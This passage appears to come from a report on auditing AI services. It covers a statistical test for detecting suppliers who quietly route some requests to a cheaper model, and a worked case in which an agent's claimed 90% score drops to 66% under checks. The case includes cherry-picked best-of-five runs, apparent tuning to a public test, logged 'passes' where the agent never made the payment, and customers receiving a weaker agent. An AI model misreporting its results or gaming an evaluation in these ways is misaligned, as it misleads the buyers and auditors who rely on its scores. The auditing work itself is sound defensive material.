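Statistical tests can look for a substituted model directly, but substitution is harder to detect when a supplier sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one established test did no better than chance when a supplier replaced 20% of the answers.

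*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a better test. The auditor sends 200 requests and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be from that model. Honest suppliers often change settings such as the amount of randomness, which makes all the answers look a little odd, so the test first adjusts for that. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are too many. An audit costs less than $0.16 in model fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

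The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. When the supplier replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time with 200 requests.

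An alarm isn't proof of cheating. If 50 of 1,000 suppliers cheat, a false-alarm rate of 6.9% would flag about 66 of the 950 honest ones. A second audit with new requests would clear most of them. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so this test can't check models whose makers keep them private. The auditor must also see the model's own answers, which an agent's harness may edit or hide.

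### A reported 90%, check by check

Suppose a rater investigates the claim that the refund agent completes 90% of tasks. Each test has 300 tasks:

| Evidence | Tasks completed | What the rater learns |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's claim | 270 (90%) | Nothing yet about how the maker got the score |
| Settings | 261 (87%) | The maker ran the test five times and published the best; this is the average |
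| Full logs | 252 (84%) | In about nine passes per run, the agent never made the payment |
| Independent rerun | 249 (83%) | The corrected score holds up |
| Secret tasks | 225 (75%) | The agent does worse on tasks it hasn't seen |
| Ordinary customer account | 198 (66%) | Customers seem to receive a weaker agent |

Chance variation between runs is enough to explain the first drop. If an agent succeeds 87% of the time, the best of five runs will score about 89% on average, so 90% is only slightly lucky. The one-point gap between the logs and the rerun is also well within chance.

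The drops on secret tasks and on the customer account are both about 2.4 times their standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either. If other agents do equally well on the old and new tasks, the maker probably tuned its agent to the public test. The drop on the customer account could occur if the maker sends 30% of customers' requests to a cheaper model with a 45% success rate, since 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 45% = 66%. A change in the harness or the instructions could also explain it.

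The rater should compare version hashes and ask the maker to explain any mismatch. If the model is openly available and the rater can see its direct answers, a substitution test might show whether another model was substituted. Finding no substitution wouldn't rule one out, because the test can miss an older release of the same model.

If the maker refuses to hand over the agent, the rater could run the secret tasks in secure hardware. Buyers could then verify the score of 225 out of 300 by checking the hardware's signature, but the signature wouldn't show whether customers get the same agent. Zero-knowledge proofs would be too slow to be practical here. At 150 seconds per token, proving 300 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would take one machine nearly three years.

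The rater should publish 66%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, as the score for the agent on sale. At the average cost per run in Kapoor and colleagues' study, the 900 runs behind the last three rows would cost about $1,700. Writing 600 good secret tasks would probably cost much more.
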